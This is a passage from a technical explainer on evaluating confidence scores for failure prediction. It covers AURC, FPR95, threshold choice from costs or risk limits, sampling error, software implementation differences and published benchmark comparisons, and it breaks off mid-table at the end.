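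Many researchers still use AURC, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes as a popular summary. Its heavy penalty on confident errors can also be well defended for some uses. If a system will accept only its most confident predictions, an error among them is serious, but it would barely change AUGRC. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, use E-AURC to evaluate classifiers of Android apps, where they worry about confident errors that pass without review.

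Neither measure accounts for how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves while one makes much more serious errors, and that AURC and an area that weights errors by seriousness can rank systems in opposite orders.

### Estimating AURC from a sample

A published AURC estimates the value for all the inputs that the test set represents. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, studied how good this estimate is. They mention the criticism by Traub and colleagues but still use AURC.

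They first write AURC as an average over all predictions, where a correct prediction counts 0 and an error counts −ln(1 − G). G is the share of predictions whose confidence is no higher than the error's. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6. The weights average 1, so AURC is the error rate with more weight on confident errors.

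In a sample, G is unknown and has to be estimated from the error's rank. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate is biased in general, but that it converges to the true value at a rate of √(ln n / n) for n predictions, only slightly more slowly than an ordinary average. The weights of the most confident predictions are the least certain. Zhou and colleagues also tested SELE, which earlier researchers had proposed as a lower bound on AURC and an easier target for training. In their experiments, SELE was well below the true AURC, and twice SELE tended to be above it.

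Although SELE estimates AURC inaccurately, it worked well as a training target. Further training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave an AURC of 0.0497 with the standard loss and 0.0447 with either the better estimator or SELE.

The left end of the curve is the least reliable part, since the selective risk after one accepted prediction can only be 0% or 100%. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) notes that the curve may be incomplete as coverage approaches zero. Researchers sometimes calculate AURC over only part of the curve, which changes its meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a result about language models' reasoning, but the original paper didn't state its range, so the reproduction had to calculate AURC both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage. The main comparison came out the same way for both ranges, but other comparisons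 might not.

AURC can also depend on whether predictions are pooled. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports AURC separately for each of five parts of the data, each with its own classifier and temperature. Merging the predictions into one list would mix scores on different scales and could give a noticeably different AURC.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* extends AURC to test sets that include OOD inputs. It applies separate thresholds to two scores and uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage. The resulting value can therefore never be worse than the ordinary AURC, and the paper describes it as an optimistic bound. An operator would have to choose the two thresholds without knowing the labels.

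### Choosing a threshold from costs

None of these areas determines which threshold to use. If the losses from errors and rejections are known, the usual method is Chow's rule. Suppose that accepting a wrong prediction incurs a loss of E, and rejecting any prediction, right or wrong, incurs a loss of R. If a prediction has probability p of being wrong, accepting it has an expected loss of pE, so the system should reject it when p is greater than R/E.

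For example, if a manual check costs £2 and an accepted error costs £50, the system should reject any prediction with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. With perfectly calibrated scores, that means a threshold of 0.96. MSP is often too high, so a threshold of 0.96 on MSP may accept predictions that are wrong much more than 4% of the time.

The 4% limit applies to each prediction, not to the average. Most accepted predictions will be less likely to be wrong than the limit allows, so the selective risk will be below 4%. By contrast, a system that limits selective risk to 4% can accept some predictions that are much more likely to be wrong, as long as enough safe ones offset them.

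If the scores aren't calibrated, an operator can try every threshold on labelled data and choose the one with the lowest total penalty. For the 25 predictions, the best TPR was 80% when the penalty for an accepted error was three times that for a rejected correct prediction. If the penalty is 1 for every rejection and 10 for an accepted error, the lowest total is 15, at a threshold of 0.90, where the TPR is 50%.

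### Choosing a threshold from a risk limit

An operator who can't quantify the harm of an error may still be able to set a limit on selective risk, such as 5%. On the 25 predictions, the largest coverage is 40% under this limit and 80% under a limit of 10%. A threshold may meet the limit on these predictions by luck, and the selective risk can then exceed the limit on new data. The operator therefore needs separate labelled data, called a calibration set, and a margin for chance.

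*ShiftGuard* gives a full example with a ResNet-18 that is 92.92% accurate on CIFAR-10. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix up to 21 candidate thresholds for each score, using other data.
2. For each candidate, count the accepted predictions and the errors among them in the calibration set.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the selective risk, which is the highest true risk that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors.
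4. Among the candidates whose bound is within the limit, choose the one that accepts the most predictions.

Trying many candidates increases the chance that one passes by luck, so the bound has to be stricter. The study tests 315 combinations, covering five scores and three sizes of calibration set, and divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 accepted predictions without an error are enough to certify a risk of at most 5%. The correction for multiple combinations raises that number to 171.

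This explains why small calibration sets were a problem. With 250 calibration images, at least 171 predictions had to score above the threshold if none of them were wrong, and more if some were. Neither the distance from typical images of the predicted class nor a combination of that distance with MSP and entropy met this requirement. With 1,000 calibration images, using entropy alone led to accepting the predictions for 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those predictions were wrong. The observed error rate was well below the 5% limit because the bound includes a margin for chance.

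These figures imply that the system accepted about 89% of the correct predictions and 25% of the wrong ones. The risk limit therefore led to a TPR below 95%. The study used one dataset and one training run, so the ranking of the scores is less certain than the method.

Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced a similar procedure for neural networks in 2017. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses it to identify molecules from mass spectra, and compares scores by the coverage they reach at a given risk limit. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) likewise measures the largest coverage possible at a required accuracy. These measures match an operator's decision more closely than AURC does, but a score that does well at one limit can do badly at another.

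### When the data change

The TPR at a fixed threshold can change when the data change. For the normally distributed score A, described earlier, a threshold of 0.355 gives a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 43%. If a new camera lowers every score by 0.5, the same threshold gives a TPR of 87% and an FPR of 33%. The operator then rejects 13% of correct predictions instead of the intended 5%.

FPR95 would not reveal this change, because calculating it on labelled images from the new camera involves setting a new threshold. The new threshold would be 0.5 lower than the old one, and FPR95 would again be 43%. To find out what would happen in use, a researcher would have to keep the old threshold and report its TPR and FPR on the new images.

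The guarantee in *ShiftGuard* also no longer holds when the data change, because it assumes that calibration and future images come from the same population. An operator can monitor coverage without labels and treat a sudden change as a warning, but can't identify the cause from coverage alone. In the example with an FPR95 of 47.5%, a fall in coverage from 91.2% to 85.5% could mean that accuracy has fallen from 92% to 80%, or that accuracy is unchanged and the system is rejecting more correct predictions.

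Herzog and colleagues tested a way of updating the threshold without labels. At the start of each month, they reset it so that the system would reject a fixed number of apps, based on the scores from the previous six months. They applied this to malware classifiers over 30 months. For most of the classifiers, rejecting the least confident predictions lowered the F1 score of the rest. (F1 combines precision and recall for the malware class, so it can fall even when selective risk falls.)

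For one method, CADE, errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical of the training data, where confidence was high. Resetting the threshold controls how many apps analysts have to check, but it can't correct a score that ranks errors above correct predictions. Jiang and colleagues prove that even when accuracy is known, unlabelled scores aren't enough to determine which of two confidence scores will select the more accurate predictions. An operator needs some new labels to know the TPR or the selective risk after a change.

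## Sampling error and differences between software implementations

FPR95 is a proportion of the classifier's wrong predictions, so an accurate classifier leaves few cases to measure it on. A classifier that is 99% accurate on 10,000 test images makes 100 errors, and each one counted as a false positive adds one percentage point to FPR95. Small differences between published values can therefore be due to chance. They can also arise because software libraries choose the threshold by different rules.

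### The MNIST results as numbers of images

The MNIST results in the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues rest on very few images. Here are the counts inferred earlier for their two small networks, a perceptron with one hidden layer and a convolutional network, with Monte Carlo dropout added:

| Score | Perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 14.87% = 29 of 195 | 5.56% = 5 of 90 |
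| Monte Carlo dropout | 15.15% = 30 of 198 | 5.26% = 5 of 95 |
| Trust Score | 12.31% = 24 of 195 | 10.00% = 9 of 90 |
| ConfidNet | 11.79% = 23 of 195 | 3.33% = 3 of 90 |

For the perceptron, 195 is the smallest number of errors that can give 11.79%. For the convolutional network, multiples of 90 such as 180 would also fit the three scores that share its predictions, but the 2020 follow-up makes 180 unlikely. There, Corbière and colleagues report both AURC and E-AURC, whose difference is the best possible AURC and depends only on the error rate. For the convolutional network the difference is 0.00003 to 0.00004, which implies an error rate of 0.8% to 0.9%, or 80 to 90 errors. With 180 errors it would be 0.00016. For the perceptron, the same calculation gives about 210 errors. The match is only approximate because the 2020 figures are averages over five training runs.

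ConfidNet's improvement over MSP on the convolutional network, from 5.56% to 3.33%, therefore amounts to two images. Over the five runs in 2020, MSP averaged 5.53% and ConfidNet 5.32%, a difference of about a fifth of an image. Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest average, 5.03%. More of the improvement on the perceptron remained in the five-run averages, which were 14.88% for MSP and 11.61% for ConfidNet.

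Monte Carlo dropout's random runs can change the predictions, so its rates have different denominators. On the convolutional network in 2019, Monte Carlo dropout and MSP each accepted five errors, and Monte Carlo dropout had a lower FPR95 only because it made more errors in total.

### The standard error

If the threshold were fixed in advance, the number of accepted errors would follow a binomial distribution. With m wrong predictions and an FPR of f, the standard error of the FPR is:

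√(f(1 − f)/m)

For 5 accepted errors out of 90, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.2-point gap between MSP and ConfidNet. The Wilson method, which suits small counts, gives 95% confidence intervals of 2.4% to 12.4% for MSP and 1.1% to 9.3% for ConfidNet.

The standard error of FPR95 falls slowly as the number of misclassified images grows. At an FPR95 of 40%, a standard error of one percentage point requires 2,400 misclassified images. A classifier with 95% accuracy needs 48,000 test images to produce that many, and one with 99% accuracy needs 240,000.

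The threshold adds some uncertainty of its own, because it comes from a sample of n correct predictions. On a new sample, the same threshold would accept slightly more or less than 95% of them. If the FPR rises by s points for each point of TPR near the threshold, the variance for large samples is approximately:

f(1 − f)/m + s² × 0.95 × 0.05/n

For the normally distributed score A from earlier, f is 43% and s is about 1.9. With 9,500 correct and 500 wrong predictions, sampling error in the wrong predictions contributes 2.2 points to the standard error, and sampling error in the threshold contributes 0.4. Adding their variances gives a total standard error of about 2.3 points. With 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions, the threshold contributes 1.9 points and the total is 2.9. Error in the threshold therefore matters most for classifiers with low accuracy, which have fewer correct predictions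 to set it from.

Reversed FPR95 is also less precise when there are few wrong predictions, because it uses them to set the threshold. For score A with 9,500 correct and 500 wrong predictions, its standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, nearly all of which comes from sampling variation in the threshold.

### A bootstrap for FPR95

The slope s is hard to estimate from real scores. A bootstrap avoids the problem by repeating the whole calculation on resampled data:

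1. Draw n correct predictions at random from the n in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw m wrong predictions from the m in the test set in the same way.
3. Find the threshold from the resampled correct predictions and calculate FPR95 on the resampled wrong ones.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times.

The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives a confidence interval. Step 3 has to find a new threshold each time, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the threshold.

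Resampling the correct and incorrect predictions separately keeps the classifier's accuracy fixed. This is appropriate for FPR95, which doesn't depend on accuracy. For selective risk, a researcher should resample all the predictions together so that the number of errors also varies.

Bootstrap resamples contain only errors that are already in the test set. If none of 90 errors comes close to the threshold, every resample will give an FPR95 of 0%. But if the true rate were 3.3%, a sample of 90 errors would still contain no accepted errors about 5% of the time.

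### Two scores on the same errors

MSP and ConfidNet score the same predictions, so their results are not independent. If one accepts an error, the other may well accept it too. Any difference between their false-positive rates comes only from the errors that one accepts and the other rejects.

If the scores are equally good, an error accepted by only one of them is equally likely to favour either score. On the convolutional network, MSP accepted five errors and ConfidNet three. If MSP accepted the same three errors as ConfidNet and two more, both disagreements favour ConfidNet. Two disagreements would favour the same score half the time by chance, so the p-value is 0.50. If the scores had no accepted errors in common, the disagreements split five to three in ConfidNet's favour and the p-value is 0.73. The difference is far from significant in either case.

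For the perceptron, MSP accepted 29 errors and ConfidNet accepted 23. The p-value for this difference depends on how many errors both accepted. It is 0.03 if MSP also accepted all 23 that ConfidNet accepted, and 0.49 if they accepted none in common. Readers can't work out the overlap from the published rates, so a paper that compares two scores should report how many errors each accepted that the other rejected.

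This test treats both thresholds as fixed, but a paired bootstrap does not. For each resample, the researcher applies both scores to the same predictions, finds a threshold for each score, and records the difference in FPR95. Comparing two separate confidence intervals is a poor substitute because the intervals can overlap even when one score is consistently better.

### Training runs and datasets

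Many papers report the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 over several training runs of the classifier. The standard deviation captures differences due to random starting weights and the order of the training images. Repeating the training usually makes it clear when a result depends on one lucky run. But every run uses the same test images, so the standard deviation doesn't show how much FPR95 would change with new test images.

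The 2020 results are consistent with this. For MSP, the standard deviation between runs was 1.42 points on the perceptron and 1.25 on the convolutional network, smaller than the binomial standard errors for a single run, which are about 2.5 and 2.4 points. Averaging over more runs would make the mean look more precise without adding any test images. A researcher can cover both sources of variation by resampling both the runs and the test images, using the same resampled images for every run.

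A method that wins on a few datasets may not win on a new one. A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues raised this concern about the comparison between their method, ConfidNet, and a simpler alternative in which the second network learns directly whether a prediction is right or wrong. ConfidNet's AUPR was higher by about 0 to 2 points on three datasets, which the reviewer called not statistically significant "even at p = 0.1". The review doesn't show a calculation, but if the methods were equally good, ConfidNet would win on all three datasets 12.5% of the time, which is consistent with the reviewer's claim.

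### Three rules for reaching 95%

A test set rarely has a threshold with a TPR of exactly 95%, and software deals with this in different ways.

- **First to reach 95%.** The program uses the highest threshold that gives a TPR of at least 95%, as in the definition used here. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* follows this rule, as do the Python libraries detectors and probly.
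- **Nearest to 95%.** The program uses the threshold whose TPR is closest to 95%, even if it is lower. This is the rule in *metric_utils.py*, a Python file on GitHub, and in Torch-Uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr*, whose developers adapted it from Hendrycks's code for finding anomalies in images.
- **Interpolation.** The program draws a straight line between the points on either side of 95% and reads off the FPR. The source code of detectors contains a line that would do this, but its developers have disabled it.

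If every prediction has a different score, the TPR changes by only 1/n at each step, and the three rules almost agree for large test sets. But if many predictions share a score, they all fall on the same side of any threshold, so the TPR can jump past 95%.

Suppose a language model states its confidence in steps of 10%. Accepting answers at 90% or above gives a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 80% raises the TPR to 99% and the FPR to 80%. FPR95 is then 80% by the first-to-reach rule, 50% by the nearest rule and 56% by interpolation.

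The 50% figure is too favorable, since the system keeps only 94% of the correct answers. An operator could achieve the interpolated value by accepting a random fifth of the answers at 80%. A paper should state the TPR its threshold actually gives, whichever rule it uses.

Programs also need to group tied scores before counting. According to a comment in *metric_utils.py*, scores typically have "many tied values", and the code uses only thresholds between distinct values. Without this step, the result could depend on the order of the stored predictions. If the correct predictions came first, the program would treat every tie as correctly ranked.

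The libraries also differ in which inputs they count as positive. The detectors library counts familiar inputs as positive, whereas PyTorch-OOD counts OOD inputs. Torch-Uncertainty has a setting for the positive label, but its code never uses the setting in the calculation and always treats nonzero labels as positive. Setting the positive label to 0 therefore gives the same result as setting it to 1.

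### Saturated softmax scores

Softmax probabilities can tie because computers store them with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, MSP rounds to exactly 1 when the largest logit exceeds the second largest by more than about 17 and the other classes are negligible. In 16-bit half precision, a gap of about 8 is enough. A very confident classifier may therefore give thousands of predictions the same score.

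These ties affect FPR95 only if more than 95% of the correct predictions have an MSP of exactly 1, because otherwise the threshold is below 1. Reversed FPR95 is much more vulnerable to them, since detecting 95% of the errors may require a threshold close to 1.

Suppose a classifier makes 90 errors, 5 of them with an MSP of exactly 1, and 60% of its correct predictions have an MSP of 1. Rejecting every prediction with an MSP below 1 catches 85 errors, or 94.4%, and rejects 40% of the correct predictions. Catching more errors requires rejecting every prediction.

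A fixed grid of thresholds creates further ties. PyTorch-OOD rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and compares them with 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds, with a comment that this number is enough. It uses the grid only for AUTC and calculates FPR95 from all distinct scores. A program that used the grid for reversed FPR95 could not separate an MSP of 0.9995 from an MSP of 1. If 80 of the 90 errors and 25% of the correct predictions fall below the highest usable threshold, the results are:

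| Rule | All distinct scores | Grid of 1,000 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| First to reach 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest to 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Interpolation | 46% | 66% |

The classifier and its predictions are the same in all six cases. Rescaling can make the grid even coarser for scores without an upper limit. If one prediction scores 1,000 and all the others score between 0 and 10, only about ten of the thresholds help distinguish those others from one another.

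Researchers can avoid most saturation by calculating the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes, from the MSP formula given earlier. The sum gives the same ranking as MSP in reverse, and computers store numbers near 0 far more precisely than numbers near 1.

### A false-discovery rate reported as FPR

In patch matching, a coding error caused the evaluation procedure for two networks, MatchNet and TFeat, to compute the false-discovery rate (FDR) instead of FPR95. *Working hard to know your neighbor's margins* (Mishchuk, Mishkin and colleagues, 2017) credits Michel Keller with finding the error. FDR is the share of accepted cases that are negative, FP / (FP + TP). In failure prediction, this is the selective risk.

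The error was easy to miss because the patch test has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. At a TPR of 95%, FDR then equals f/(f + 0.95), where f is the FPR, and this is close to f when f is small. MatchNet's mean FDR was 7.74% and its mean FPR was 8.05%. TFeat's were 6.47% and 6.64%. FDR is lower than FPR when the FPR is above 5% and higher when it is below 5%, so the error made weak descriptors look slightly better and strong ones slightly worse.

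In failure prediction, the same error would replace the FPR95 of 38.6% for Zhu and colleagues' DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with the selective risk of 2.2%. Both rates appear in the function "fpr_and_fdr_at_recall" in *metric_utils.py*, but it returns only the FPR, and the expression for the FDR is left as a comment.

### Pooled pixels or an average over images

In segmentation, where a classifier labels every pixel, there are two ways to calculate FPR95. Pooling combines the pixels of all images and uses one threshold. Per-image averaging calculates FPR95 for each image, with its own threshold, and takes the mean. Torch-Uncertainty's *SegmentationFPR95* uses per-image averaging, which its documentation describes as the convention for detecting OOD pixels. PyTorch-OOD offers both methods, and its documentation warns that pooling can require a lot of memory.

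The results can differ greatly. Suppose that a daytime image and a night-time image each have 900 correct pixels and 100 wrong ones, with these scores:

| Image | Correct pixels | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Night | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

Within each image, every correct pixel scores higher than every wrong one, so the average per-image FPR95 is 0%. A single threshold that keeps 95% of all correct pixels must lie between 0.50 and 0.60. It accepts every wrong pixel in the daytime image and none in the night-time one, so the pooled FPR95 is 50%.

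The pooled value is more relevant to an operator who will use one threshold for all images. Per-image thresholds depend on the true labels, which are unknown in use. Averaging per-image values prevents a few images with many wrong pixels from dominating the result, but it gives an image with 10 wrong pixels as much weight as one with 10,000. FPR95 is undefined for an image with no wrong pixels. PyTorch-OOD stops with an error when an image lacks either familiar or OOD pixels, so users have to leave such images out.

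Treating pixels as independent samples also overstates precision. Corbière and colleagues count each pixel as a sample in their CamVid experiments, where FPR95 was 63.87% for MSP and 61.52% for ConfidNet. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object and are misclassified together, so a binomial standard error based on the number of wrong pixels would be far too small. A bootstrap should resample whole images, or whole sequences when frames come from the same video.

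## Comparing results from different classifiers

Each classifier makes its own errors, so FPR95 values from two classifiers measure performance on different failure-prediction problems. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a worse FPR95.

### Fewer errors but a higher FPR95

Suppose that classifier A labels 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. The threshold that keeps 95% of its correct predictions also keeps 20 of the errors and rejects the other 80. Classifier B labels the same images, correcting 60 of the 80 rejected errors and making no new ones. This leaves B with 40 errors, and the same 20 pass B's own 95% threshold.

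| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 900 | 960 |
| Errors | 100 | 40 |
| Correct predictions accepted | 855 | 912 |
| Errors accepted | 20 | 20 |
| FPR95 | 20% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Predictions rejected | 125 | 68 |

B has a much worse FPR95, but a user would prefer it. It gives the user 57 more correct predictions and no more errors, and leaves 68 predictions to check by hand instead of 125. FPR95 rises only because B corrected the errors that were easy to detect. Of the 40 images that both classifiers got wrong, each system accepts 20.

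The same effect can make a worse classifier look better. If A made another 100 errors and the system rejected all of them, FPR95 would fall from 20% to 10%, while selective risk would rise from 2.3% to 2.6%.

The result in this example depends on which errors B corrects. If B had corrected 60% of the accepted errors and 60% of the rejected ones, 8 of its 40 errors would be accepted and FPR95 would still be 20%. Comparing FPR95 across classifiers is therefore misleading when the errors one of them avoids are unusually easy or hard to detect. The two FPR95 values alone don't show whether that is the case.

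### The objection in the literature

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to areas under ROC and precision-recall curves in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They compared ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Averaging changes some predicted labels, so each ensemble has its own set of errors. They concluded that these areas can assess how well a single model's errors can be detected, but that values from different models are "incomparable". Corbière later made the same objection in almost the same words. The objection applies equally to FPR95, which uses the same division into correct and wrong predictions.

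Another reason AUPR-Error is hard to compare is that it rises with the error rate. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), a paper on training one network to imitate an ensemble, the models' AUPR typically differed by about as much as their classification performance. This made it hard to tell whether a higher AUPR came from better detection or from a higher error rate.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, apply the objection to confidence scores that require a change to the classifier, such as a different loss function. A change that lowers accuracy might add errors that are easy to detect, and detecting them would improve the method's results.

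If a paper also reports accuracy and the classifiers labelled the same test images, a reader can calculate how many correct and wrong predictions each system accepts, as in the table above, and compare those counts. They show that B is better at this threshold, but not which confidence score would be better if both classifiers made the same errors.

### Fixing the classifier or counting its accuracy

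The simplest solution is to hold the classifier fixed and change only the score. This works for MSP, entropy and any other score calculated from a trained network without changing its predictions. But Jaeger and colleagues object that it excludes many methods researchers want to compare, including dropout and new loss functions. Reporting accuracy beside AUROC shows how these methods affect accuracy, but to rank them, researchers must then decide how much weight to give it.

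Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which combines the classifier's accuracy with the ordering of its predictions. They keep the network architecture and training procedure the same for all scores as far as possible, so that any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the method under test. Ashukha and colleagues suggest the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of accepted predictions against the share rejected. This area equals one minus AURC, because accuracy is one minus selective risk and the share rejected is one minus coverage.

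Both recommendations use the share of rejected predictions instead of a fixed confidence such as 0.9, because two classifiers with different softmax temperatures can have very different numbers of predictions above 0.9 even if they rank their predictions equally well.

The choice of measure affects how ConfidNet compares with Monte Carlo dropout. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, AURC was 0.0670 with dropout and 0.0727 with ConfidNet, so dropout gave the better system. On CIFAR-10, the two were almost tied, at 0.00523 with dropout and 0.00532 with ConfidNet.

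A combined measure such as AURC has the opposite weakness, since it can improve because the classifier is more accurate rather than because the confidence score is better. Jaeger and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer (ViT), a different type of network that had already been trained on a large image collection. On CIFAR-10, the ViT's AURC was 0.00095, about a sixth of the convolutional network's 0.00562. Most of that improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 94.4% to 98.8%, while AUROC rose only from 93.7% to 94.9%. AURC is therefore suited to choosing a whole system, while AUROC or FPR95, measured on a fixed classifier, is suited to choosing a confidence score.

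Ashukha and colleagues found a similar dependence in log-likelihood, which scores the probability a model gives to the true class. After they tuned the temperature, its correlation with accuracy across their models was above 0.95. Ranking classifiers by such a measure may add little to ranking them by accuracy.

### A benchmark with shifted images

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods from fields that had mostly tested them separately. They trained classifiers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, BREEDS, iWildCam (photographs of wild animals) and CAMELYON (images of tissue). They then tested them on ordinary test images and under three kinds of change:

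- **Corruption.** The image has noise, blur or a similar defect. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR images.
- **Sub-class shift.** The class is known, but the particular kind is new. An example is a classifier for apes and bears that receives a species of ape missing from its training data.
- **New classes.** No label is correct. The new class can be close to the known ones, such as a meerkat for the ape-and-bear classifier, or far from them, such as a house number.

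The tests on new classes excluded images from familiar classes that the classifier got wrong, because those errors would have obscured how well each score detected the new classes.

The scores included MSP, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, the largest logit and several scores from Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image. They also included ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor that trains a network to output its own confidence. For the ViT, the comparison also included the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes. Most results are averages over five training runs.

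These are some of the AURCs for the convolutional network, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better):

| Score | iWildCam | CAMELYON | CAMELYON, sub-class shift | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, sub-class shift | CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 10.1 | 143 | 70.2 | 230 | 321 |
| MSP with dropout | 52.6 | 6.93 | 151 | 67.0 | 217 | 318 |
| Largest logit | 90.2 | 10.1 | 143 | 87.6 | 233 | 270 |
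| ConfidNet | 143 | 5.04 | 132 | 72.7 | 232 | 285 |
| DeepGamblers | 101 | 4.08 | 218 | 89.8 | 376 | 291 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 33.8 | 282 | 91.3 | 241 | 338 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat the softmax baselines (MSP with or without dropout) across a realistic range of failures. They write that one of these baselines was best or close to best on all ordinary test sets and under every kind of shift except new classes.

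The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. On CAMELYON, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than both baselines, with and without the shift. DeepGamblers had less than half the AURC of plain MSP on ordinary CAMELYON images, but it was much worse than MSP under the shift. CAMELYON results varied so much between runs that the researchers used ten runs instead of five. The specialised methods were also inconsistent, and ConfidNet, for example, had more than twice the AURC of MSP on iWildCam.

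The benchmark also shows that saturated softmax scores can reverse a comparison between classifiers. On CIFAR-10, rounding in 32-bit precision affected about 82% of the ViT's predictions, and its AUROC was 85.9%, compared with 93.7% for the convolutional network. In 64-bit precision, the ViT's AUROC rose to 94.9%, while the convolutional network's was unchanged.

FPR95 would probably have avoided this reversal, because at most 83% of the ViT's correct predictions tied at 1. For any measure based on ranking, Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit precision or temperature scaling before the softmax.

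### Do calibration and OOD methods help?

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested popular calibration methods on four types of network and found that they often made failure prediction worse, although a researcher might expect better-calibrated confidence to make errors easier to detect. They extended the comparison to OOD methods in their 2024 study, which includes the DenseNet results given earlier.

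Some of the methods retrain the classifier:

- Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels.
- Label smoothing asks for slightly less than 100% probability on the correct class.
- Focal loss gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies well.
- LogitNorm prevents the network from lowering its training loss simply by making all its logits larger.
- Outlier Exposure adds unrelated images to the training and teaches the network to be unsure about them.

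Other methods, such as ODIN, described earlier, only calculate a new score from a trained network. The energy score combines all the logits before the softmax, ReAct limits unusually large internal activations, and the largest-logit score skips the softmax.

The 2024 results for a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 are averages over three runs. The number of accepted errors follows from multiplying FPR95 by the number of errors on the 10,000 test images:

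| Method | Accuracy | FPR95 | Errors accepted | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 94.30% | 43.33% | 247 | 9.52 |
| Mixup | 94.69% | 40.71% | 216 | 16.27 |
| Label smoothing | 93.86% | 45.98% | 282 | 25.89 |
| Focal loss | 93.87% | 41.40% | 254 | 9.89 |
| LogitNorm | 92.64% | 56.27% | 414 | 12.57 |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.76% | 46.89% | 293 | 10.10 |
| ODIN | 94.30% | 59.32% | 338 | 20.82 |
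| Energy score | 94.30% | 53.89% | 307 | 15.13 |
| ReAct | 94.30% | 69.70% | 397 | 17.67 |
| Largest logit | 94.30% | 53.01% | 302 | 14.93 |

The scores in the last four rows use the same classifier as MSP, so the comparability objection doesn't apply to them. All four have a higher FPR95 and a higher AURC than MSP, which is good evidence that they rank this network's errors less well. But the size of the difference depends on the network. On a Wide ResNet, ReAct had an FPR95 of 31.6%, compared with 30.2% for MSP.

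For that Wide ResNet, the published accuracy is 94.78% with ReAct and 95.91% with MSP, which would mean that the predictions differed. The lower figure is probably a misprint, because AURC minus E-AURC depends only on the error rate and is nearly the same for both methods (0.00084 for ReAct and 0.00085 for MSP).

The classifier retrained with focal loss has a lower FPR95 than the one trained the ordinary way, but it makes about 613 errors instead of 570, and the system accepts about 254 errors instead of 247. As in the invented example, the less accurate classifier has the lower FPR95. Seven more accepted errors are too few to show that focal loss made the system worse, but the lower FPR95 is not evidence that it made the system better.

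LogitNorm lowered accuracy and raised FPR95, so the system accepts about 414 errors instead of 247 and is worse as a whole at this threshold. This doesn't establish that its confidence score is worse, because the new errors might be harder to detect.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on the measure, as it does with mixup. In the 2023 study's CIFAR-10 results, mixup lowered FPR95 but raised AURC on all four networks. It also improved the accuracy of the ResNet110 in the table, so lower accuracy can't explain that network's worse AURC. A more likely explanation is that mixup left more errors among the most confident predictions, where errors affect AURC strongly and FPR95 hardly at all. An operator who keeps 95% of the correct predictions would be better off with mixup, but one who accepts only the most confident predictions may be worse off.

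On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered AURC on three of the four networks. On two of those three, E-AURC rose slightly, which suggests that the gain came from higher accuracy rather than better ranking of predictions by confidence. These results are exceptions to the general finding that calibration methods are useless or harmful for failure prediction.

The 2024 study also overstates the changes in AURC. It describes the increases for mixup and label smoothing on the ResNet110 as 6.75 and 16.37 "percentages", but its table lists AURC multiplied by 1,000. The average selective risk therefore rose by about 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points.

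The effect of temperature scaling is easier to judge because it leaves the predicted labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet110, AUROC was 90.76% without it and 89.15% with a temperature chosen on separate validation images. Choosing the temperature on the test images, which an operator could not do, raised AUROC only to 90.88%.

### Perfect calibration without separation

Suppose that a classifier for ten kinds of animal labels 900 clear photographs and 100 blurred ones. It is right on 99% of the clear photographs and 40% of the blurred ones, which makes 931 correct predictions and 69 errors. Here are three ways to assign confidence to these predictions:

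| Confidence for clear photographs | Confidence for blurred photographs | Calibrated? | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
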